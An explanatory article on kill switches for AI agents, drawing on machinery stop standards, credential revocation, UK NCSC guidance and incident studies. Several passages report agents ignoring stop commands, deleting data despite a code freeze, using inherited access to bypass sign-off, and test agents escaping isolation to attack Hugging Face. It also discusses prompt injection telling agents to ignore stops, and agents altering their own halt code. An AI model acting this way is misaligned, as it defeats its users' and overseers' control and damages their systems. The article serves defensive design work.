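# Kill switches for autonomous AI systems

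## What a kill switch is and how emergency stops work on machines

A kill switch is a single control that immediately halts everything an autonomous system is doing. The idea comes from machinery, where engineers more often call it an emergency stop. Examples are the red button on a lathe and the cord that runs along a conveyor. Lawmakers have applied the idea to AI systems, which now run code, send messages and make payments without a person behind each step. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people can interrupt a high-risk AI system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) argues that this vocabulary hides most of the difficulty, because the switch is only a technical device, and people and institutions still have to organise the stopping. This section starts with the device because emergency stops in factories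 have long had written rules.

Several other controls resemble a kill switch but work differently. An ordinary shutdown saves work and switches parts off in a sequence that protects the equipment. A kill switch stops the system faster, but may damage the machine or lose the work. A pause suspends activity but leaves the system with its power, access and half-finished task so that it can resume. With an approval prompt, the system proposes an action, such as deleting a file, and waits until a person agrees. Refusing blocks that deletion but doesn't stop anything already under way. An automatic cut-out, such as the thermal switch in an overheating motor, trips without human action when a measured quantity passes a preset limit, whereas a kill switch can also be used for trouble that no designer foresaw. The distinction between cut-outs and kill switches is somewhat blurred in practice, because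 a monitoring program can trigger the same switch that a person would press.

### Agents, harnesses and models

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software, called a harness, that lets it take actions. The model alone only turns text into more text. The harness sends the model a task and a record of what has happened so far, then reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to run a command or open a web page, the harness does so, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back. This repeats until a reply marks the task as finished or something interrupts the loop.

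The model does nothing between calls, so if the harness stops calling it, the agent cannot choose any new action. But a program the agent has already launched keeps running, and a payment order that has reached the bank stays there. A switch that halts the loop but not the activity it started does not meet the definition above.

Hands-free operation means running a system without a person approving each action. It is appealing because someone who has to confirm every command cannot leave the desk. Without those confirmations, though, the kill switch may be the only way a person can still step in.

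Who can withdraw the model itself depends on where it runs. A hosted model runs only on its provider's servers, and customers reach it over the internet, so the provider can cut everyone off. That happened in June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez recounts that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, the last on July 1. Anyone can download and run the files of an open-weight model. Its developer can take down the download page, but the copies on other people's computers keep working, and no one can shut them all off.

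### What the machinery standards require

The main rules for emergency stops are in ISO 13850, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function meant to avert or reduce a hazard to people, the machine or work in progress. A single human action must be enough to start it. The standard exempts hand-held machines and any machine on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

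Engineers sort the ways a machine can stop into stop categories. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines these categories, and the motor maker JVL reproduces the definitions in one of its manuals.

In a category 0 stop, the control immediately removes power from the machine's actuators (the motors, cylinders and other parts that produce motion). A motor then coasts to a standstill unless a mechanical brake stops it sooner, according to *Stop-categories (EN 60204)* from the drive manufacturer Lenze. This type of stop suits a short belt conveyor, because a light belt coasts only for a moment.

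Category 1 is for machines that would coast too long if their power were cut immediately. The drum of a large industrial centrifuge, for example, may keep spinning for minutes without power. The drive therefore stays powered while it slows the drum at a set rate, and its power is cut once the drum stops.

A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on afterwards. For example, a milling machine may halt its table so that the operator can measure the workpiece, while the motor holds the table in position. Eaton, which makes electrical equipment, warns against using this category to switch off in dangerous situations, probably because a motor with power can move again if its controller malfunctions. According to the clause of the electrical standard that JVL quotes, an emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment of the machine.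 Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* lists the same three categories from NFPA 79, the US standard for industrial machinery.

Some parts of a machine may need power even after an emergency stop. According to the European Commission's guide to the EU's machinery law, power may be needed to prevent parts from falling, and cooling or dust extraction may have to keep running. ISO likewise allows for magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece by magnetism and would release it if they lost power. This is consistent with the ban on category 2, because the ban covers the parts that produce motion, and a chuck only holds the workpiece. Someone therefore has to work out beforehand the machine's safe state, a condition in which the halted system does no further harm. The conveyor is safe with no power, but a crane with a load in the air has to keep holding it up.

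Three further rules concern the stop command itself. The first is that the emergency stop must always be available and must override every other function in every operating mode, though it must not interfere with fire suppression or the release of trapped people. A machine in a special maintenance mode, with its normal controls disabled, must still stop when someone presses the button.

The second rule is that the button must latch, which means it locks in when someone presses it and the stop command stays in force after they let go. While the stop command is in force, no start command may take effect. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the edition before the current one, lists mechanical latching and the requirement that a person reset the stop by hand among its significant changes from the 1996 text.

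The third rule covers reset. Unlatching the button must not start the machine. It only permits a restart, which takes a separate action on the normal start control. Under the 2006 text, a person had to go to the place where someone had triggered the stop to reset it, and if people had pressed buttons in several places, each one needed its own reset. For machines with a pull-cord, the instructions had to include a check of the machinery along the whole length of the cord before resetting, to find out why someone had pulled it.

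ISO also requires designers to build the function so that a person can decide to use it without thinking about the consequences. In an emergency a split-second reaction may be crucial, which is the reason the European Commission gives for making the controls visible and within quick reach. The designer therefore has to consider the consequences in advance, so that a bystander only has to operate the control. This works as long as a sudden stop is nearly always harmless, which is true of a conveyor but not of a chemical plant that has to shut down in sequence.

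### Why the button never replaces the guard

ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary protective measure and forbids using it as a substitute for safeguards, mainly because it takes time to work. A fence protects workers even if they haven't noticed the danger, but an emergency stop protects them only after someone has recognised the danger, reached the button and pressed it, and the machine has come to a stop. By then, a worker's hand may already be between a machine's rollers. The worker in danger may also be the person least able to reach the button, so the European Commission says extra stop controls may be necessary inside danger zones where someone could be trapped.

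Guards, by contrast, can work without anyone's judgement. An interlocking gate sends a stop command whenever it is open. If the moving parts take a long time to stop, EU law also requires a lock that keeps the gate shut until the risk of injury has passed.

ISO notes that an emergency stop does not count as protection against an unexpected start. A technician who climbs into a machine to repair it should not rely on the latched button, since a colleague who does not know she is inside could release it and press start. She needs to isolate the machine from its energy supply and lock the isolator.

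The same reasoning applied to AI agents would make the kill switch secondary to limits on what the agent can access. An agent without access to the payment system does not need to be stopped mid-payment. It would be a mistake to justify giving the agent wider access on the ground that somebody can always press stop.

### Fail-safe wiring and the dead man's switch

While a machine runs, current flows continuously through its emergency stop button. Pressing the button breaks the circuit and halts the machine. A cut wire or dead power supply also breaks the circuit, so the machine halts and somebody comes to see why. If pressing the button instead closed a circuit, as a doorbell does, a cut wire would disable it and nobody would find out until they needed it. Emergency stops are therefore fail-safe, meaning that a fault in the stop mechanism itself halts the system, although this occasionally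 causes unnecessary stops.

This scheme fails if the metal contacts weld together, which can happen after many switching cycles, because the circuit then stays closed even when someone presses the button. For the button itself, ISO's solution is "direct opening action", in which rigid parts force the contacts apart without relying on a spring. Further along the circuit, safety relays use two sets of contacts in series, so that either set can cut the power on its own, and a feedback circuit blocks the next start if one set has stuck. These measures are meant to prevent a single broken part from disabling the stop or going unnoticed for long.

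The European Commission recommends clamps and brakes that engage when power is removed or, where that is impossible, ones that use stored energy, such as a spring or a reservoir of compressed air. According to its guide, a stop command must also remain in effect if the power supply fails afterward.

An emergency stop button works only if someone presses it. A dead man's switch instead stops the system unless someone or something keeps signalling that it may continue. A train driver, for example, holds down a handle, and letting go cuts the power and applies the brakes. On a powerboat, a cord connects the operator to the engine switch, and if the operator falls overboard, the cord pulls out and the engine stops.

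A dead man's switch can keep signalling that the operator is alert when they are not. In the Waterfall rail disaster near Sydney in 2003, the driver had a fatal heart attack and the weight of his body kept the pedal down. Modern trains therefore add a vigilance device, which sounds at intervals and brakes the train if the driver does not respond. Boat owners sometimes disable the switch by tying its cord to the boat instead of themselves, and some of the resulting accidents have been fatal.

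European law already applies the principle to machines without a driver on board. Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the older directive in January 2027, remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Under a related rule, autonomous mobile machinery with a supervisory function, which sends information and alerts to a person at a distance, must not be able to operate while that function is inactive. The supervisor may only order the machine to start, stop, or move to a safe position.

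For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent would be permission that expires, such as a credential (a key, password or token that lets it use a service) that lapses after ten minutes unless a person or a monitoring program renews it. The lesson of Waterfall applies here too. If a script renews the credential automatically, the renewals don't show whether anyone is watching.

### Five steps, and where software breaks the pattern

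Every stop has five steps. Someone or something notices trouble, decides to stop the system, and sends the signal. The system then halts, and someone later restarts it safely. A stop can fail at any of these steps, but machinery standards deal mainly with the last three.

Perez describes an accident at Davis station, near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Some tried to help and two pulled at him, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them until a transit employee halted the escalator at 5:21. The man died ten days later. Nothing in the account suggests that the button was faulty. People noticed the emergency but failed at the second step, deciding to stop the machine. This was about as easy as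 such a decision gets, because the danger was in plain view and nobody needed permission.

Much of the practice for machinery is also useful advice for designing software. A stop command for an agent should override its current task and stay in force until a person lifts it. The reset rule matters especially because operators commonly set up servers to restart any program that exits unexpectedly. A halted agent on such a server could restart within seconds, which ISO forbids for machines such as lathes.

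Emergency stops in factories rest on assumptions that are rarely stated and do not carry over to AI agents. One is that there is a single machine, or at least a known group of machines, to stop. ISO does state this one, using the term "span of control" for the predetermined section of machinery that a given button covers. By default that is the whole machine, and ISO tells designers who choose a different span to consider the physical layout and what a person can see from the button. An agent has no such fixed boundary. It can start processes on other computers, including other firms' computers, and Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

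The factory button also depends on the machine having one power supply, or a few known ones, because it stops motion by cutting the power. An AI agent's model may run in one company's data centre, its harness on a customer's laptop, and a program it launched in a third place. Unplugging the laptop stops only the harness. Cutting power to the data centre would also stop many other people's work, and it would not recall messages already sent.

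Anyone who can see trouble on an escalator is standing next to the stop button, but the people who see an AI agent causing harm may not be the ones running it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

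A factory motor behaves the same whether or not it has a stop circuit, and it cannot alter the wiring. An AI agent may come across the code that would halt it among the files it works on, and with broad enough permissions it could change that code. Perez argues that AI agents pose a new problem because a sufficiently capable system might act strategically to bypass or resist interruption. He thinks engineers have made real progress on this problem but have not reached a robust solution.

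## What has to be cut off to halt a software agent

The parts that keep a software agent running are often on different computers with different owners, so there is "no single plug to pull", as Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The table lists the places where someone can cut an agent off, starting with the nearest.

| Cut-off point | Who holds the control | How fast it acts | What keeps running |
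|---|---|---|---|
| A message telling the agent to stop | Anyone who can instruct the agent | When the model next reads its messages, if it then complies | Everything, until then |
| The running process | Whoever administers the computer that runs the harness | Almost at once | Programs the agent started separately, and jobs on other machines |
| Queued and scheduled work | Whoever administers the queue or scheduler | At once, for jobs that have not begun | Jobs already under way |
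| Credentials | The account's owner and the service that issued them | Anywhere from seconds to hours | Work that needs no login, and sessions already open |
| Tools | Whoever runs the harness or the gateway for tool calls | At the next tool call | Calls already accepted, and any route around the gateway |
| Network access | The network's administrator | Within seconds | Programs on the agent's own machine, and requests that outside services have accepted |
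| The model | The provider of a hosted model, or whoever runs a copy of an open-weight one | At the next call to the model | Programs already launched, and agents that can switch to another model |
| The data centre | Its operator | As soon as the operator carries out the order | Services and copies in other data centres |
| The AI chip (proposed) | Whoever issues its operating licence | When the current licence runs out | Chips without the mechanism, and programs on ordinary processors |

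### What each cut leaves behind

If an agent that pays a company's invoices starts paying the wrong supplier, the quickest useful step is to end the agent's process. But a script that the agent launched to work through the batch may keep paying. Running the agent inside a container, a sealed-off environment that holds all its programs, helps because shutting down the container ends everything in it.

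Work the agent has scheduled for later is easier to miss. If it has scheduled a payment run for midnight, the scheduler will start that run even if the agent no longer exists. The queued instructions may also come from someone other than the owner. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a trading agent whose dashboard an attacker had accessed. Nobody noticed the instructions queued there until 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency, had left the wallet, a loss of about $106,200.

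According to an opinion piece in Gulf News, the business would have to check whether each payment order already sent was pending, completed or still possible to stop. Customer records need checking too, since halting further changes does not correct those already made.

Cutting off tools is more selective. Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular, quoted in IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, recommends sending agents' tool calls through a gateway that can inspect them for oddities such as a sudden spike in requests. An operator can also block calls at the gateway while the agent keeps running. This works only if the gateway is the only route to the service. For example, an agent that can write its own scripts and has a key to the payment system in a file can call that system directly.

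Blocking only the tools that change things, while letting the agent go on reading, may not be enough, as Carl Heaton of the consultancy Steelwise explains in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (2026). Fetching a web page can trigger a confirmation or a password reset on the remote site. An agent that can read private data and open outside connections can also leak that data by putting it into the web addresses it visits. Cutting the network prevents both, but a program on the same machine can still delete local files.

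Cuts made farther from the agent stop more at once, including unrelated work. A model provider can usually block one customer's account, and in an extreme case it can withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A data centre operator can shut down servers, storage and networking. According to the trade publication A-Team Insight, emergency powers to do this could work in the UK for a workload concentrated in one place, where they might stop a training run or suspend a model service. However, a service spread across several cloud regions may keep running elsewhere.

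A kill switch for an agent is therefore best thought of as one command that triggers several cuts. The employee in the example should not have to find the process, the scheduler and the bank login one by one. Someone has to connect these to the command beforehand, which requires a list of everything the agent can reach.

### Why the stop needs its own channel

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. In 2026, a director at Meta who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) watched her OpenClaw agent begin mass-deleting her Gmail inbox. It kept deleting after she repeatedly told it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote. She had to get to her computer and end the process there. By then, the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang and colleagues.

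They don't establish why the commands failed, but such a message can fail in several ordinary ways. A harness may hold new messages until the agent finishes its current steps. If the agent has started a script that deletes emails in bulk, the script will run to its end whatever the model reads. Or the model may read the message and carry on anyway. Ending the agent's process stops the agent even if the harness holds the message or the model ignores it, and it also stops the script if the script runs in the same process.

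A stop message sent this way is just more text to the model. Wang and colleagues make the same point about rules that users set in advance. A prohibition in a prompt arrives through the same channel as the task and has the same standing, so the agent weighs it against everything else it has read. In July 2025 a company founder put Replit's coding agent under an explicit freeze on code and actions, but it deleted his production database anyway.

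The model also receives other people's text through this channel. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or document, and one who can tell the agent to send money can also tell it to ignore any later request to stop. A stop request sent this way is therefore least reliable when an attacker has manipulated the agent, which is when the owner most needs it to work.

The harness can provide a separate channel on the same device by treating the word "stop" as a command to itself and ending the loop without passing the word to the model. The user still types into the same window, but whether the agent stops no longer depends on how the model interprets the message. This would still fail if the harness had frozen or lost its connection to the messaging app. A more reliable option is an independent program, with its own login and network connection, that ends the process and withdraws the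 agent's credentials. The agent should have no permission to change that program. The program also needs protection from intruders, because anyone who breaks into it can shut down legitimate work.

### What 695 incidents show about control

The inbox case comes from a Carnegie Mellon University study of how things go wrong between people and AI agents. Wang and colleagues searched two public collections of AI incidents, which together held 3,754 records, for agent products, an "agentic" tag and keywords in titles. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against its news reports and dropped 255, mostly because the system was not really an agent or the harm did not arise between the agent and a person. That left 695 incidents from 2016 to 2026.

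From these they built a list of 12 kinds of failure, revising the definitions over more than sixteen rounds. They also recorded how independently the system was working. In low-autonomy cases, a person was involved in each contribution the system made. In high-autonomy cases, the agent led and the person only delegated, approved or observed. Two of the researchers separately coded a fifth of the incidents, and their results agreed closely, especially on autonomy.

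One kind of failure is insufficient control, meaning that users could not easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent. The study counts 81 such incidents, 45 at low autonomy and 36 at high. The low-autonomy cases include fairly simple devices, such as a German man's Alexa speaker that started playing music at full volume at two in the morning while he was out. He couldn't stop it from his phone, and his neighbours called the police, who went into the flat and unplugged it.

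The inbox case belongs to a separate group of 42 incidents in which someone recognised a problem and tried to intervene but did not regain control. Seventeen of these involved systems with high autonomy. In one of them, an Australian telecommunications company's incident-management bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot did not recall the technicians already on the road.

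People who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had been using to direct the system. They used a second device, asked an administrator or, in the Alexa case, had the police unplug the device. Wang and colleagues noticed this pattern in the cases but give no count, so its frequency is unknown. The cases are also strongly affected by selection, because an agent that stops when its user says "stop" rarely makes the news. They therefore cannot show how often telling an agent to stop works, but they do show that it sometimes fails and that people had often not prepared another way to stop it.

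The counts are also incomplete. The researchers examined 280 of the records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. If the rest are similar, the search missed roughly 230 incidents. However, none of the 23 needed a new category, which is some reassurance that the list of failures is complete.

Their main recommendation is for controls between full delegation and complete shutdown. When Figma's design tool kept reproducing Apple's weather app, for instance, the company disabled the whole feature because it had no narrower way to constrain it. People may put off stopping a system if that means losing everything it does, so finer controls could make them more likely to intervene. A kill switch would still be needed, because a control that halts one activity is of little use when nobody knows which activity is causing the harm.

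### Revoking access or letting it run out

Revoking an agent's credentials does not require the agent's cooperation, or even knowing where it is running. But revocation can be much slower than one might expect.

When an agent logs in to a service, it typically receives a token, a string of characters that it attaches to each request. Some services look up every token in a central record, so a revoked token stops working at the next request. Others check only that the token's digital signature is genuine and that the token has not expired. This avoids the lookup, but the service will accept a revoked token until it expires.

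Suppose a service accepts an access token until it expires, even if an operator has revoked it. If the token is valid for 60 minutes and the operator revokes it after ten, it keeps working for another 50 minutes, during which an agent that sends one request a second could send 3,000 more. If the agent also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens, the operator has to revoke that too, or the access may continue indefinitely.

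The alternative is the expiring permission that the previous section likened to a dead man's switch. Suppose each permission lasts 30 seconds and a separate service keeps renewing it. To halt the agent, the operator tells that service to stop renewing. The last permission then lapses within 30 seconds, and no message has to reach the agent or the services it uses.

An expiring permission also stops the agent when nothing is wrong. If the network fails and a renewal does not get through, the permission lapses just as it would in an emergency. How often this happens depends on two numbers. Call the life of each permission *L* seconds and the interval between renewals *r* seconds:

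- after the last renewal, the agent can keep its access for at most *L* seconds;
- the agent is sure to survive an outage only if it is shorter than *L* − *r* seconds.

If a token lasts 30 seconds and the agent renews it every 30 seconds, a brief outage at the wrong moment halts the agent. Renewing every 10 seconds keeps the same 30-second limit but gets the agent through outages of up to about 20 seconds, provided it retries promptly. More frequent renewal adds traffic. A thousand agents renewing every 10 seconds send 100 requests a second, while a thousand agents with hourly tokens send about one request every 3.6 seconds.

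The best setting therefore depends on what the agent can do. Thirty seconds is short for an agent that tidies a calendar, but one coding agent deleted a company's production database in roughly nine seconds. Where a single request can do serious harm, the service has to look up the token every time, even though this means refusing all requests when it cannot reach the record.

Neither method necessarily closes connections that are already open. Deleting an SSH key, which administrators use to log in to remote computers, normally blocks new logins but leaves existing sessions open. Somebody has to end those separately.

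Revoking access is also awkward when an agent uses a person's login, because cutting off the agent locks the person out too. Sharing access can also let an agent bypass safeguards. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so avoided the two-person sign-off that production changes normally require. Wang and colleagues report that it deleted and recreated an environment, which took one of Amazon's cloud services offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Sherlock advises giving each agent an identity separate from that of the person who launched it, with permissions for its task. He also told IT Brew that credentials should expire so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity".

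### The British guidance of August 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security, published interim advice on AI agents on August 20, 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions that nobody had authorized. The NCSC intends to replace the advice with formal guidance.

The NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity immediately. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, this includes restricting network access and communications with the infrastructure that runs the model, where necessary. This suggests that ending the agent's own process may not be enough. The NCSC also calls for named people to take responsibility for what agents do, with real-time monitoring and the ability to intervene in higher-risk work.

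Much of the NCSC's remaining advice would leave less to cut off in an emergency. It recommends running every agent in a sandbox, a contained environment that limits what the agent can reach, and blocking network connections by default. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, short-lived credentials. It counts API keys (which let programs use a service), SSH keys and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything a mistake or break-in could affect.

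Heaton describes four levels of network access in the guidance. At level 1, the agent can reach the whole internet. At level 2, it can reach only an approved list of destinations, and at level 3, only the service that runs its model. Level 4 allows no outside access, and the model runs inside the sandbox. DIGIT reports that the NCSC considers an isolated environment, with tools and information downloaded beforehand, the most robust approach for particularly high-risk work.

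These levels largely determine how hard it is to stop an agent. At level 1, an operator may have to trace the agent's work across any number of outside services. At level 3, cutting a single connection leaves the agent unable to choose new actions and should leave little to clean up outside the sandbox. At level 4 there is no connection to cut, so the operator has to end the processes inside the sandbox or switch off the machine. Many useful agents, including the one that pays invoices, cannot work at level 3 or 4 because their task is to act on outside systems.

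The NCSC also warns against relying only on a model's built-in safeguards, because people can bypass them, and notes that agents may discover weaknesses in their technical controls. That is a good reason to keep the stop control outside the sandbox, so that an agent that finds a flaw in the sandbox does not automatically reach the stop control. The agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, had argued in a separate NCSC statement that detecting incidents after they happen would not be enough and that developers needed strong safeguards from the start.

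An operator whose agent communicates with third-party systems should make it as easy as possible for others to tell where the activity comes from, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. A victim can block an intruding agent from its own systems, but only the operator can shut the agent down, so the victim needs to know who the operator is. Hugging Face lacked this information when it fought off OpenAI's agents in July.

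### Kill switches for sale

Several companies now sell kill switches for agents. The descriptions below are the vendors' own claims, and coverage of the products cites no independent tests.

MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that works mainly by blocking the credentials an agent needs. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The vendor claims that the kill order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", Axios reports. This is plausible for credentials that MuleSoft controls, because blocking them does not depend on the agent's behaviour. It would be less plausible for a key that the agent got elsewhere, or for a token that an outside service checks only for its expiry time.

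The US cybersecurity company CrowdStrike includes an AI Kill Switch in Falcon Guardian, its product for monitoring agents inside an organisation. According to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, the kill switch lets a security team terminate an agent where it runs, prevent it from launching again and cut off its access to the organisation's network. Blocking the relaunch matters on servers that restart stopped programs automatically. The product presumably cannot terminate an agent on a machine that the organisation does not manage.

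JetStream Security's kill switch revokes one agent's access while the others keep working. The product keeps a map of what each agent may access and who is responsible for it. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* adds that the system records every action with a timestamp and that the revocation is reversible. An operator can give the agent its access back, but this does not restore whatever the agent has deleted.

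Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, objects that all this concentrates on the easier part of the problem. He told Cybernews that having a way to stop agents doesn't show anyone when to use it, and that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. He has a commercial interest too, but his point is sound. It counts most against the products that can stop exactly one agent, because that precision is an advantage only if the operator picks the right one.

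These products also work only on the buyer's own systems. Jason Rebholz, who runs the agent-monitoring company Evoke Security, told IT Brew that a universal off-switch is close to impossible today, and compared it to shutting down the internet worldwide. He advises companies to control their own agents and treat everyone else's as they would any other attacker.

### Off-switches in the chips

Some proposals would build the kill switch into the hardware. Most advanced AI models run on specialised chips, so a control built into those chips could work whatever the software does, and without the cooperation of the customer or even the data centre's owner. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a 2025 paper, notes that plans for authorities to stop such activities generally centre on limiting access to large quantities of advanced chips, or on monitoring the chips' use and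 shutting them off.

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed a chip that runs only with valid authorisation, which it called an operating license. Withholding the licence would cut off the computing power that an AI system needs. In such a scheme, an authority could issue a digitally signed licence for a limited time or amount of computing. The chip would check the signature before running, and the owner would need a new licence before the current one ran out. If the authority refused, the chip would stop when the current licence was used up. Because the chip needs no signal to stop, blocking its connection to the authority would not keep it running.

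The chip would need a way to reject old licences, or its owner could store one and reuse it. It would also need a clock or counter that the owner could not set back. Since the owner has physical access to the chip and may have the resources of a large company or a state, the mechanism has to withstand physical tampering as well as software attacks. Axios reports that versions of the technology already exist, but that CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to circumvent them.

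The authority's signing key would become a target. A thief could use it to license any chip, and whoever controlled the authority could switch off a rival's data centres. That risk makes governments less likely to accept chips that someone else controls, but the scheme depends on wide adoption. CNAS suggests that countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips contain the mechanism. Chips already in use without it would remain usable until they wore out or became obsolete.

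Chips are also only one driver of AI progress. Better algorithms let developers get more from the same hardware, and the 2025 paper on halting raises the possibility that authorities would have to restrict algorithmic progress too.

Even a chip licence that worked perfectly would be a poor way to stop the invoice agent. One chip may serve many customers at once, and the licence check cannot distinguish one customer's agent from another's work. If each licence lasted a week, stopping the agent could take up to a week. Shorter licences would act faster but would bring back the trade-off with network failures, this time for whole data centres. The licence is better suited to halting a training run or a large computing cluster whose owner refuses to cooperate.

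## How trouble is noticed, and how much damage is done before the stop takes effect

A kill switch can work as designed and still stop an agent too late to prevent damage. The agent keeps working while someone notices the harm, decides to stop it and sends the command, and software acts much faster than people decide. The damage depends on how fast the agent acts and on the stopping time, which runs from the start of the harmful activity until the activity has completely stopped.

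### The stopping-time sum

For a system that works at a steady pace, the sum is:

*harmful actions = rate × (time to notice + time to decide + time to send the signal + time to halt) + actions already committed*

The rate is the number of harmful actions per second. Actions already committed are those that will take effect even after the system halts, such as payment orders that have reached the bank.

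Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each of which acts once every two seconds, and a faulty instruction makes everything they do harmful. Together they take 100 harmful actions a second, which adds up to 10,000 if the company needs 100 seconds to halt them and 180,000 if it needs 30 minutes. Any actions already committed when the agents halt add to these totals.

Suppose the 100 seconds consist of 60 to notice, 30 to decide, 5 for the command to reach the agents and 5 for them to halt. Cutting the time for sending and halting from 10 seconds to 5 would prevent 500 harmful actions, while noticing twice as fast would prevent 3,000. This example supports what Ariel Parnes told Cybernews in criticizing commercial kill switches, that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

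This calculation is a simplification. Agents can speed up or start other agents, which makes the damage grow faster over time. Counting actions also makes sense only when each does about the same harm, and a deletion that closes a business does far more harm than ten thousand duplicate emails.

### Waiting for a person to notice

A person can trigger a stop only if they are looking and see it as their job to act.

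In February 2026, a man fell and was trapped by an escalator at Davis station. People noticed almost immediately, but for more than twenty minutes riders on the staircase beside the escalator walked past him and a marked stop button. *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (Elevator World, 2026) reports that a passer-by called the emergency number about 18 minutes after the fall. An employee of the transit authority, the MBTA, stopped the escalator roughly four minutes later.

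Accounts of the call differ. According to Infobae's *Revelaron imágenes del trágico accidente donde un hombre murió atrapado* (2026), which draws on Boston news reports, the employee arrived before anyone had contacted the emergency services. The station's inspector had started his shift at 4:45 and was working through the opening checklist when the man fell. On either account, nearly all the stopping time went into deciding. If someone did call at 18 minutes, they had decided to act but chose a method that took minutes, when pressing the button would have taken seconds.

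Nobody has established why the riders left the button alone. They may not have known they were allowed to press it, or each may have assumed that someone else was dealing with the problem. Perez treats the inaction as unusual and cites a study of security-camera footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. A street fight is a different kind of emergency, but bystanders did act in other escalator accidents nearby. In June 2026, passers-by pressed the emergency stop when someone's loose clothing caught in an escalator, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). On July 31, a woman's clothing caught in the same escalator at Davis station. Elevator World's *Segundo incidente en las escaleras mecánicas del MBTA* (2026) reports that a fellow rider hit the button and she escaped with an injured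 hand. Three accidents are too few to show how often bystanders act, but they show that the outcome can depend heavily on one person nearby.

Someone supervising an AI agent has a harder job than those riders. A payment to the wrong supplier looks much like a payment to the right one, and the supervisor may not be watching when it goes out. Wang and colleagues found that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between check-ins with them. Whoever deploys the agent sets that interval. The founder whose database Replit's agent deleted learned of it only afterwards, too late to stop it.

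The longer an agent runs between reports, the more damage it can do before anyone notices. An agent that acts every two seconds and reports only after two hours can take 3,600 actions before its owner has any reason to worry. More frequent check-ins would reduce that number, but people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its automated system sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes while staff tried to find out why. The firm lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

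The fault was in a router, a program that took each customer's order and split it into smaller ones to send to the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if switched on.

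In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router's servers to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail customers. The code reused an order marker that had once activated Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a colleague to check the work. A marked order would now start Power Peg on that server but be handled correctly on the other seven.

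The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when an internal system began sending staff emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened almost an hour and a half later. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began processing marked orders. Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 trades a second. Senior staff quickly noticed large positions building up at the open. But the positions appeared in an account that collected leftovers from several sources, and the staff could not tell which source they came from. Their monitoring program sent no alerts and did not display the limits for each account, so anyone watching had to know them already. It also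 fell behind when trading was heavy and then showed wrong figures.

Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

This was an understandable mistake, since engineers usually want to know what is wrong before they intervene. But stopping the router required much less knowledge than repairing it, because staff only had to know that its orders were wrong. Disconnecting it after five minutes would have limited the damage to about 440,000 trades at the average pace, and probably fewer, because the failed repair increased the pace later by adding more faulty servers.

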